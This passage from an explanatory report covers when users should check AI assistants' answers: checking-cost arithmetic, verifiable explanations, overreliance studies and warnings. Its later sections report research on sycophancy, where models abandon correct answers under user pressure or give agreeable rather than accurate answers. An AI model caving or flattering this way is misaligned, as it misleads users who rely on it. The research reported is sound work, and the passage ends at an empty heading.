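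Other people skip checking because it takes time. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, quote an American survey respondent who doesn't check because "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". That can be sensible, depending on what is at stake.

### When a check pays

Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss that finding the error would avoid, *r* the chance that the check catches the error if there is one, and *c* the cost of checking. Acting without a check loses *pL* on average. Checking costs *c* and still leaves (1 − *r*)*pL*, the average loss from errors that the check misses. So a check pays when

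*r* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose Ines has a non-refundable $400 flight. An assistant tells her that the four months left on her passport are enough for the country she is visiting. She had thought the rule was six months, but she puts the chance that the assistant is wrong at only 5%. If it is wrong, the airline will turn her away. Reading the country's entry rules online would take half an hour, which she values at $10. If reading them is certain to expose an error, the check is worth 1 × 0.05 × $400 = $20, twice the value of her time, so she should read them.

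But the rules may run to several pages, with separate provisions for transit, nationality and type of visa. If Ines would notice a mistake only 30% of the time, the check is worth $6 and still costs $10. The check is worth less than it costs whenever *r* is below 0.5. Some people keep *c* low by checking only when something looks wrong, but *r* is then close to zero for errors that look plausible. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 99 of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know.

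The conclusion changes again if the assistant does the check. *FineVerify* (2026), which tests a method for verifying answers found on the web, prices searches at one cent each. A single attempt by GPT-5-mini at the paper's research questions cost 11 cents on average, and a procedure that made several attempts and verified them piece by piece cost 45 cents. At 45 cents, even a check that catches 30% of errors is well worth making for Ines. A check that catches every error would be worth making unless the chance of a mistake were below about 1 in 900. However, the company pays for the search and Ines bears the loss, so a company watching its costs may skip a search that she would gladly have paid for. Whether the side that can check more cheaply also ought to do so is a separate question of fairness.

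In a dispute, *p* differs from the assistant's general error rate because the user's objection is itself evidence. In the earlier example of a user who objects only when she has a definite reason, the assistant was wrong in about 32% of disputes. At that *p*, even Ines's poor check would be worth $38. *p* also depends on which answer the user would act on without checking. Marta meant to act on her own memory, so her *p* was the chance that she was wrong, about 69% on the illustrative figures used before. With a month's rent at stake, spending five minutes at the drawer was well worth it.

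People can choose how long to check, but the rule covers only whether to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a missed error wastes 600 minutes, and an error caught in time wastes 10. If *p* is the chance that there is an error, the first minute of checking has roughly a *p*/5 chance of finding it and saving 590 minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if *p* is above 5/590, or about 0.85%.

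A user who checks for the best length of time stops when the chance of an uncaught error has fallen to that same 0.85%. A better assistant may therefore save her time without reducing the number of errors she misses. If its error rate falls from 10% to 5%, her check shortens from about 12 minutes to 9, but she still misses an error in 0.85% of the answers. Making errors easier to find does reduce the number she misses, since halving κ halves the 0.85% threshold.

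On the same figures, a user who thinks an assistant with a 10% error rate is wrong only 1% of the time loses an average of 33.5 minutes per task, including time lost later to the errors. A user who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers, not people. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none.

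Some evidence suggests that people weigh the effort of checking too. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports experiments in which overreliance fell when explanations made the AI's answer easier to verify and when participants earned more for a correct answer.

### Explanations that a user can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, she has to solve the maze herself to check, but if it draws the path, she only has to check whether the path crosses a wall. The drawing doesn't have to show how the AI found the path.

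In another of their examples, an AI classes a film review as positive and highlights the admiring phrases that led it to do so. The highlights may accurately record how the AI reached its answer, but they don't show that the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Highlighting works much better for the question of where Albert Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted source saying he was born in Ulm settles it.

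Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 decision tasks from published experiments. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let the person verify the AI's answer, and it never clearly helped the two do better together than either did alone. The person could verify the answer in the other five, and the pair did better than either alone every time. The split may be less clear-cut than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already available.

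If verification is effortless and perfect, even an inaccurate AI is useful. Suppose a person classifies 80% of a set of images correctly and an AI only 10%. If she can see when the AI is right, she can take those answers and do the rest herself, which raises her score to 82%.

Verification can also be one-sided. If a proposed path crosses a wall, that path fails, but the maze may still have a way through. An assistant can show Nadia that the appeal period runs from the date on the letter by quoting one paragraph. But if it tells her that no rule allows a late appeal, one paragraph isn't enough, and she has to know that it read all the rules. Comparisons are also hard to verify. Fok and Weld expect that showing the path to one exit won't help someone decide which of three exits is nearest, but that showing the shortest path to each would. By this reasoning, an assistant that recommends the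 cheapest electricity tariff should list the prices of the others.

The user also needs enough knowledge to recognise a right answer. An account of how pressure behaves in a sealed heating system won't help Omar much. He would do better with a test that he can read for himself, such as whether water comes out of the air valve on the expansion vessel, which would mean that the rubber membrane inside has failed. (This test is one-sided too, since a vessel can also fail by losing its air.)

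Making an answer easier to verify saves more time when many people ask the same question. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) notes that an author structures a scientific paper's argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If 10,000 people ask an assistant about the same rule, and quoting the relevant paragraph saves each of them five minutes of checking, together they save more than 800 hours.

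### Many small checks

Some answers are too long to verify all at once. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, start from Fok and Weld's criterion and borrow a model from computer science, the interactive proof, in which a very powerful prover tries to convince a verifier who can do only limited work. The assistant is the prover, and the user is the verifier, who questions it one detail at a time.

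In their main example, an assistant proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before any discussion, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker has overlapping sessions. She draws one requirement at random, asks the assistant for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15, the check fails whatever the assistant says, and she rejects the claim. If the check passes, she has a little more evidence for the claim and draws again. She accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold she fixed in advance. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects it by default, which doesn't mean the schedule has a conflict.

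Suppose the schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks exactly one. Checking one requirement at random misses the problem 95% of the time. If the organiser makes no mistakes, the probability that *n* independent checks all miss it is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. In the protocol, each pass multiplies her evidence by 1/0.95, and she accepts the schedule when it reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

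Fifty-nine checks are inefficient for 20 requirements, because checking each requirement once would settle the matter. She needs that many because she draws from the whole list each time and so repeats herself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same inefficiency in their own example, a schedule with 100 requirements. It must pass at least 332 checks if the organiser carries out 90% of them correctly, although checking each requirement once without error would be conclusive. Random checks are more efficient when a claim is wrong in many places. If the schedule broke five of the 20 requirements, 11 checks would be enough.

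The protocol has two guarantees. If the claim is false, the probability that the organiser ever accepts it is at most the limit she chose, however cleverly the assistant answers, because it can't change the list, the draw or the records. If the claim is true, the probability that she accepts it is at least the product of *a* × *c* over all the rounds, where *a* is now the chance that the assistant answers adequately and *c* is the chance that she carries out the check correctly.

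More checks protect better against false claims, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail by accident. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, she needs 60 passes in the 20-requirement case. Her guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule is then only about 55%, even if the assistant makes no mistakes. If she carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, she needs 66 passes, and the guaranteed chance falls to about 0.1%.

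Small checks are most useful when a person can't reliably do the complete check. Zhang and colleagues give the example of verifying the product of two 20-by-20 matrices, with a target error rate of at most 5%. Under their assumptions, a person who does the whole multiplication makes a mistake about 6% of the time. Five small randomised checks, each of which exposes a wrong product at least half the time if done correctly, limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to about 3%. If the whole multiplication were half as demanding, it would also meet the target, and there would be less reason to split up the check.

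The theory assumes that the claim is definitely true or false, which excludes most advice. It also requires a known lower limit on how often a check exposes a false claim and on how often the user carries it out correctly. In the scheduling case, the first limit comes from having a complete list of requirements. Even then, the guarantees don't cover errors in the records. Few everyday disputes meet all these conditions. A user can list every ingredient to check for nuts in a recipe, but she can't list everything that could be wrong with a diagnosis.

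Nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably. The simulations used only models, with one defending an answer and another challenging it. They left out the prescribed random checks and the threshold, so the results don't test the guarantees. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 93.5% of the time when Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted its answer unrevised, and 51.1% of the time otherwise. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unrevised but only 25.0% of its right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check hard claims and challenged only the ones it partly understood. A lay user questioning an assistant about tax law could easily do the same.

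### Whether an assistant can check itself

The easiest way to check an answer is to ask the assistant whether it is sure. This check is independent only if the cause of the original error doesn't also make the assistant miss it the second time.

In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small models answered questions about medical images and then judged the answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers, which makes *r* about 0.29. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. Hiding the first answer and having the model solve the problem again did not help much, because the model gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. These models could not search the web, so the figures may not apply to the assistants most people use.

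At Ines's stakes, a self-check with an *r* of 0.29 would be worth $5.80, far more than it costs. But she would learn little from a pass. If the answer had a 5% chance of being wrong, a pass would lower that chance to about 3.6%, even if the check never rejected a right answer.

In practice, self-checks do reject right answers. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that most models judged their own answers correctly 60 to 80% of the time, and that letting them revise based on those judgments mostly broke more answers than it fixed. The reason is partly arithmetic. If an assistant is right 95 times in 100 and doubts a fifth of its right answers, it will doubt 19 right answers and at most 5 wrong ones.

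Having a model check an answer again provides some information about whether it is right. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model assessed wrong answers it had not produced. It changed the answer in 99% of trials when the answer belonged to a different question, in 93% when it was on topic but clearly wrong, and in 75% when it was plausible. Plausible errors are therefore the most likely to survive, and a user who checks only suspicious answers will miss them too.

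Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower question. They took two conflicting answers, identified what in the image would distinguish them, and had a fresh copy of the model check the image for only that, without showing it either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

Checking with a different model may also help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using a different model. Song also had to exclude some records of doubtful origin,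 so the evidence is tentative. Models from different companies can also share mistakes, as the legal and forecasting tests showed.

A self-check is much more independent when the assistant consults something outside itself. The same model that gave Nadia the earlier answer also read the appeal rules and might have misread them, but its earlier answer could not change what the rules said. The user still has only the assistant's word for what it found unless it shows her the passage. If Ines's assistant quotes the paragraph on passport validity and links to the page, she can check it in perhaps three minutes instead of half an hour, using $1 of her time. The check is then worth making even if she would catch a mistake only 30% of the time.

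## How people check, accept and reject what assistants say

A three-minute check helps Ines only if she makes it and reads the page correctly. Otherwise she may go on believing the wrong rule. So we need to know both whether people check and what they believe afterwards. Researchers have measured what people believe far more often than whether they check.

### Measuring reliance

The usual experiment comes from older research on how people use each other's advice. A "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains. The easiest measure is the agreement rate, or how often the judge's final answer matches the advice, but it can't distinguish good reliance from bad.

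Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Alma accepts the 80 right answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Ben accepts 80 answers at random, of which, on average, 64 are right and 16 are wrong. Both agree with the assistant 80% of the time, but Alma ends up right on all 100 questions and Ben on an average of 68.

We can tell Ben and Alma apart by counting right and wrong advice separately. Ben accepts 80% of the wrong answers, which is overreliance, and rejects 20% of the right ones, which is underreliance. Alma does neither, but she may not have relied on the assistant at all. If she already knew every answer and never looked at the advice, her results would be the same. To rule this out, researchers have to ask for her answer before they show her the assistant's.

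*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, 20 of which did this. Such an experiment can record the following outcomes on a yes/no question.

| User's first answer | Advice | User's final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | She took good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | She refused good advice (underreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | She kept her right answer |
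| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The advice talked her out of a right answer (overreliance) |
| Right | Right | Right | They agreed from the start |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | They shared a mistake |

Many studies also count the last row as overreliance, even though the advice may have had no effect. Ten of the 22 studies use two rates, introduced in 2023, that leave out the last two rows. Relative AI reliance is how often users who were initially wrong accepted correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often users who were initially right rejected wrong advice.

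Suppose a user gets 60 of the 100 questions right at first, and her errors are independent of the assistant's. On average, the assistant is right and she is wrong on 32 questions, and the reverse is true on 12. If she chooses the right answer in three-quarters of each group, she ends up with 81 right answers, compared with 80 if she accepts everything the assistant says. A user who can't tell good advice from bad may therefore be sensible to accept all of it, even though her relative self-reliance is then zero. She can show "overreliance", in the sense of accepting a wrong answer, without having been unreasonable to accept it.

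Some studies only test whether a person does better with the AI than alone. Accepting everything would pass that test in this example, because it raises her score from 60 to 80 even though she catches no errors.

An experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) could detect both accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. Participants first answered the questions in a survey. For the first four rounds of advice, the experimenters picked two questions that the participant had answered correctly and two answered incorrectly. The adviser, either another participant or a language model, argued for the right answer in all four rounds or in only two. Participants learned the right answer after each round, whereas people using an assistant at home often don't.

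### What users type back

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, took 489,283 assistant answers from real conversations and paired each with the user's next message. Some users had publicly shared their conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity, and the rest were ChatGPT users who had agreed to be recorded. A language model classified the users' messages and found that 368,644 of them responded to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users visibly questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these cases and carried on in the rest.

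Biswas and Lin classify a question such as "Are you sure?" as checking, though the user hasn't yet looked at any source, and an objection such as "The notice says Monday" as challenging. The logs contain only what people typed. If a user confirms an answer on a government website and moves on to her next question, the classifier counts her as accepting it unquestioned. If she finds that the answer was wrong and closes the window, the study leaves that answer out, because it includes only answers that received a reply. The logs also can't show who was right, so 28.7% might be too little questioning or too much, depending on how often the answers were wrong.

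The study also measured how often answers gave users something to check. Of the answers that drew a qualifying reply, 31.9% appealed to research, reports, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained an explicit web address. A small audit found that about a third of the apparent appeals to authority were misclassified, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. The 1.33% is probably too low, because the records don't preserve everything that users saw. For example, only 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity, which is built around web search, include a written address. But the rate was also low, at 2.5%, in the collection from consenting ChatGPT users. When an answer cites "official guidance" without a link, the user has to find the guidance herself.

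In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying replies, users questioned or disputed answers more than 70% of the time. Conversations that opened with a technical problem (14.0%) or a search for information (12.4%) were more likely to fall into this group than those that opened with a writing task (5.2%). Technical errors may be easier to notice, for example when a program doesn't run.

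The assistant's wording made little difference to how users responded. When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were about 10% more likely, in relative terms, to question it rather than accept it, and 4% more likely to dispute it. Answers with links drew noticeably more questions and objections, but assistants may supply more links on contested subjects, so this doesn't show that links make people suspicious.

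### What people say they do

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey in which 38% of users said they always verify a language model's output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. The survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025. Of its 192 participants, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, 187 used language models.

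The 38% is probably too high for the general public. Ryser and colleagues recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, and their questionnaire included an example of a model's false answer. Some participants who claimed to verify everything also admitted relying on summaries without question. The same paper cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they rely on AI output without verifying its accuracy.

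In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the chatbot's answers were right. Participants could search the web using a button next to the chatbot or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Eighty-two participants opened at least one non-AI page on every question, while 63 never opened one. Nearly all of this variation came from differences between people rather than between questions.

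That makes checking look like a personal habit, but the experiment was unlikely to find much else. All six questions were trivia with a £0.10 bonus each, so participants had no reason to check one more carefully than another. The search button and the tracking probably encouraged checking, and many people dropped out when they learned that they had to install the extension.

Opening more ordinary web pages did not make participants more likely to be right. People who consulted other AI tools more often scored better overall, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools most, so they may just have been better at searching. The questions also put web search at a disadvantage, because the researchers wrote most of them about points on which online sources conflict. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The official answer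 was 2009, for France, and the chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, for Estonia. Yazan and colleagues concede that Estonia would be correct if the question were about the first country to *declare* such a right, but a careful participant who agreed with the chatbot would still have counted as overreliant.

A search can also mislead people outside the laboratory. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching online about false or misleading news articles made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate them as true.

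They also tested whether a friendly manner affects judgement. Half of the participants had a chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that these participants agreed with it were about twice as high as with the neutral version. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's manner when they explained their decisions. The result is tentative, however, because the friendly version had no significant effect on how often participants were right.

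Earlier experiments had found that people relied too much on AI. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) showed that people followed AI advice against clear evidence, which left them and others worse off. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) asked people to research cars using either a language model or an ordinary search engine. Those using the language model tended to accept its first answer, even on difficult tasks where it was often wrong.

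Doubting an answer doesn't always stop people from accepting its errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a model's answers and recorded 77 people as they solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Those who caught more errors tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted, while those who caught fewer often copied whole passages. Some of the latter hesitated and asked the model a follow-up question, but then accepted the error anyway. The time limits were tight enough that participants needed the model's help to finish, which may have made them less careful than they would be at home.

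### Rejecting right answers

Researchers have studied underreliance less, but Yazan and colleagues also found it. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, which made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong but less accurate when it was right. Over all the questions, they did slightly worse than less suspicious participants, even though half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The same suspicion would hurt their accuracy more with an assistant that is usually right. But participants rated the difficulty only after answering, so some may have rejected the answer first and then decided the question was too hard for the chatbot. Participants also didn't give their own answers before seeing the chatbot's, so the results don't show who gave up a right answer and who never had one.

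The most worrying evidence comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read a description of a patient's symptoms and imagined having them at home. They then chose what to do on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use.

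| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

Some of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

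The rest of the loss came afterwards. Depending on the model, a relevant condition appeared in 66 to 73% of the conversations. Since fewer than 34.5% of the final answers included one, participants must have left it out in roughly half of the cases where the model had suggested it. Many participants apparently couldn't tell which suggestions were good, so distrust may not be the main reason for what looks like underreliance. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

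All three models date from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes of their own. But they can't take account of symptoms the user doesn't mention.

A user who can't tell whether an answer is right can also say she doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which people could decline to answer any question. One compared 310 Americans answering the same six questions with and without access to a model's answers. People with AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for being accurate. Giving an answer is fine when the advice is good, but in a dispute where neither side has evidence, a user who would otherwise have kept an open mind may take a side.

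### Whether warnings help

Most assistants carry a notice that they can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the research on what such notices achieve. It distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, trying to verify it, succeeding, and relying on it or not. People can stop at any point. If an assistant tells Sam that the pool is closed, he might doubt it but not bother to look it up. He might look it up and find last year's timetable. Or he might find the right one and still stay at home because the assistant sounded so sure.

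All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues classify examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. When a warning doesn't change what people do, researchers therefore usually can't tell whether people ignored it or tried to check and failed.

General warnings had the weakest and most mixed results of the measures reviewed. In a randomised trial with medical students, Kıyak and colleagues found that the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not significantly change how far the students followed its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues told people why AI is an unreliable source, which made them more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

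Bo and colleagues tested a permanent disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people, who solved logic problems and estimated quantities from pictures. All three reduced overreliance on the model in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after relying on the model badly.

A general warning applies equally to every answer. If an assistant is usually right and a user becomes equally wary of all its answers, most of the answers she rejects will be right. To do better, she needs to know which answers are more likely to be wrong, so warnings about specific weaknesses look more promising. Cabrera and colleagues found that describing where an AI system tended to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues caution that there are still few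 such studies, and that none has compared how closely people examine answers on different subjects.

They also point out that the company posting the disclaimer usually advertises the product as reliable. They advise organisations not to assume that people will check an answer just because it comes with a notice that it might be wrong.

### Who checks least

In the tracked experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open an outside source. They were also more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions, which is a poor way to find its mistakes. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so checking or not checking may have affected their answers. The result still fits with other research that Blanchard and colleagues cite, in which people with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence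 in their own ability at the task reported more.

Knowing about AI also seems to help. Participants familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" were no more likely than others to check, but they were more often right when the chatbot was wrong. By contrast, participants who felt familiar with the *subject* were more likely to accept a wrong answer. But according to Raees and Papangelis, people who lack real expertise tend to rely more on AI advice, especially as the task gets harder. Non-experts may therefore rely on an assistant most for the questions where they are least able to notice its errors.

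A quarter of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they adjust how much they check to the possible consequences of an error. One reported trusting the answer completely when it would be fine to be wrong, but only 70 to 80% when it has to be correct. The maze experiments mentioned earlier provide some support for this, since they found less overreliance when a right answer paid more. But higher stakes don't guarantee good judgement, as paying for accuracy didn't stop people from guessing when they had AI advice.

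Checking also takes effort, which can use up the time that AI saves, and workers may see little reward for it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper which found that service workers fail to validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody is paying attention to the errors. Under the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, a worker who will never hear about a mistake loses little by skipping the check, even if a customer could lose a great deal.

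## How assistants respond when a user disagrees

A user who doubts an answer but doesn't want to look it up can object in seconds. If Ines says that four months left on a passport can't be enough, her assistant may repeat its answer, change it, or apologise at length without making clear whether the answer has changed. The value of objecting depends on how often assistants change wrong answers and how often they change right ones.

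### Caving, correction and stubbornness

An assistant caves when it drops a correct answer because the user objected. It corrects itself when it replaces a wrong answer with a right one after an objection, and it is stubborn when it keeps a wrong answer even though the user has given it good reason to change. The caving rate is the share of right answers that it drops, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects.

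Many tests of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, count only how often an assistant abandons a right answer when a user objects, so a program that never changed an answer would get a perfect score. Suppose two assistants each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user objects to every answer. The first assistant keeps all its answers and ends with 80 right. The second abandons 4 right answers but corrects 12 wrong ones, so it ends with 88 right, yet these tests would rank it below the first.

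Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models that resist users' claims can also resist reliable sources. They gave models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer. They presented some claims as the user's belief and attributed others to a trustworthy source, such as a textbook or an expert. Half of the claims were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted the trustworthy source's position only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, so its resistance to users doesn't show that it is more dependable. Instructing models not to be sycophantic also made them follow both users and good sources less.

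Shapira and colleagues argue that we should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. If a user cites a textbook that misprints a date, an assistant that adopts the misprinted date has given up a correct answer for a good reason. The rate at which assistants cave is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what reasons users gave.

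Stubbornness is difficult to measure for a similar reason. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) measures both stubbornness and sycophancy on the same questions, but uses documents that are deliberately false. It therefore counts a model as stubborn for keeping a true answer that a document contradicts, even though most users would want the model to keep it.

### What "Are you sure?" achieves

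Early experiments suggested that challenging a model without giving a reason mostly does harm. When Philippe Laban and colleagues asked models "Are you sure?", the models reversed about 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that assistants trained on human ratings often gave agreeable answers instead of accurate ones, and traced this partly to the ratings. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) summarises both findings, along with a later one by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues that complicates them. Kumaran's models were too confident in their first answers but overreacted to contradiction, so the same model could seem stubborn in one exchange and compliant in the next. Researchers have therefore begun to measure both how often models abandon correct answers and how often they fix wrong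 ones.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, did this with four small open models. The model answered a multiple-choice question, Lee replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model wrote a free reply before giving a final answer. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the correction rate and *k* the caving rate. The challenge repairs a share (1 − *a*)*c* of all answers and breaks a share *ak*, so accuracy changes by

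(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

This is positive only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), the break-even accuracy.

On a set of science questions, Qwen3-4B had a first-answer accuracy (*a*) of 85.9%. When challenged, it corrected 49.6% of its wrong answers (*c*) and abandoned 3.6% of its right ones (*k*). In 1,000 questions, the challenge would correct about 70 of the 141 wrong answers and lose about 31 of the 859 right ones, a gain of 3.9 percentage points. Challenges lower accuracy only when first-answer accuracy is above the break-even point, which for this model is 0.496/0.532, or about 93%. OLMo-2 7B abandoned more right answers and corrected fewer wrong ones on the same kind of question. Its break-even point was 74.2%, slightly below its first-answer accuracy of 76.6%, and it lost an estimated 1.2 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

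By the same figures, an answer that Qwen3-4B keeps after a challenge is right at least 92% of the time, up from 86% before the challenge. If the model changes its answer, the new one is right at most 69% of the time. The new answer is still more likely to be right than the old one, but the user has good reason to check it.

Lee's models have at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the largest assistants, so the rates may differ for those assistants. The rule still applies because it is only arithmetic, but an accurate assistant has more trouble satisfying it. If 96% of an assistant's first answers are right and it corrects half of the wrong ones after a challenge, the challenge lowers accuracy when the assistant also abandons more than about 2% of its right answers.

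But Lee challenged every answer, whereas users object mostly when they think something is wrong. In the earlier example of a user who objects only when she has a definite reason, the assistant was right in 68% of disputes. At that accuracy, Qwen3-4B's rates would give a gain of about 13 points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people tend to dispute harder questions, on which a model may abandon correct answers more often and fix wrong ones less often.

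In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found nearly the opposite. On 200 trivia questions, the small model Qwen2.5-7B first gave 119 right answers and 81 wrong ones. After a bare challenge along the lines of "I think that's wrong", it changed 71 of the right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 12 of the wrong ones, so accuracy fell from about 60% to 30%. In Lee's terms, the caving rate was about 60% and the correction rate 15%, so the break-even accuracy was about 20%.

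Much of the difference probably comes from how much the models could write. Tran asked for short answers and does not claim that step-by-step reconsideration would fail. When Lee cut replies off at 96 tokens (words or parts of words), Qwen3-4B lost 1.3 points on a general test of knowledge. With up to 1,024 tokens, it gained 5.7 points, because its correction rate rose from 12.3% to 43.2% while its caving rate rose only from 8.4% to 13.6%. The form of the questions may also matter, since a model that gives up on a multiple-choice answer has only three other options to consider, while one that gives up on a painter's name has to recall another painter.

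Tran also tested objections that named an answer. When the user gave Qwen2.5-7B the right answer, the model corrected 65 of its 81 errors. But when the user gave a plausible wrong answer, it abandoned 77 of its 119 correct answers. The model usually followed the user in both cases, so its agreement was little evidence that the user was right.

Evidence worked better than insistence, but only when it contained the right answer. Tran took questions that four models had got wrong twice and showed each model a sentence from a relevant document. The models corrected 90 of 111 errors when the sentence contained the right answer, but only 20 of 330 when it didn't. After the models saw a sentence without the answer, only 30% to 78% of their previously correct answers stayed correct, depending on the model. A user who pastes in a page that is on the subject but doesn't contain the answer may therefore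 lead the model to drop a correct answer.

*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models on a narrower task. It covers thirteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A simulated student shows the model a correct solution to an engineering problem about the forces in a truss and insists that the solution contains a mistake. The leading models almost always confirmed that the work was right. Each of the thirteen models rejected between 1.6% and 50.0% of the correct solutions to problems it had solved itself.

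Pressure alone does not explain all of those rejections. The student says that friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key all have a different result, which would normally be good evidence of a mistake. Apostolakis and colleagues also did not ask about correct solutions in neutral wording, so some models may doubt correct work even without pressure. Still, a model can solve a truss problem again from scratch, which gives it better evidence than the student's report of an answer key.

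### Pressure that continues

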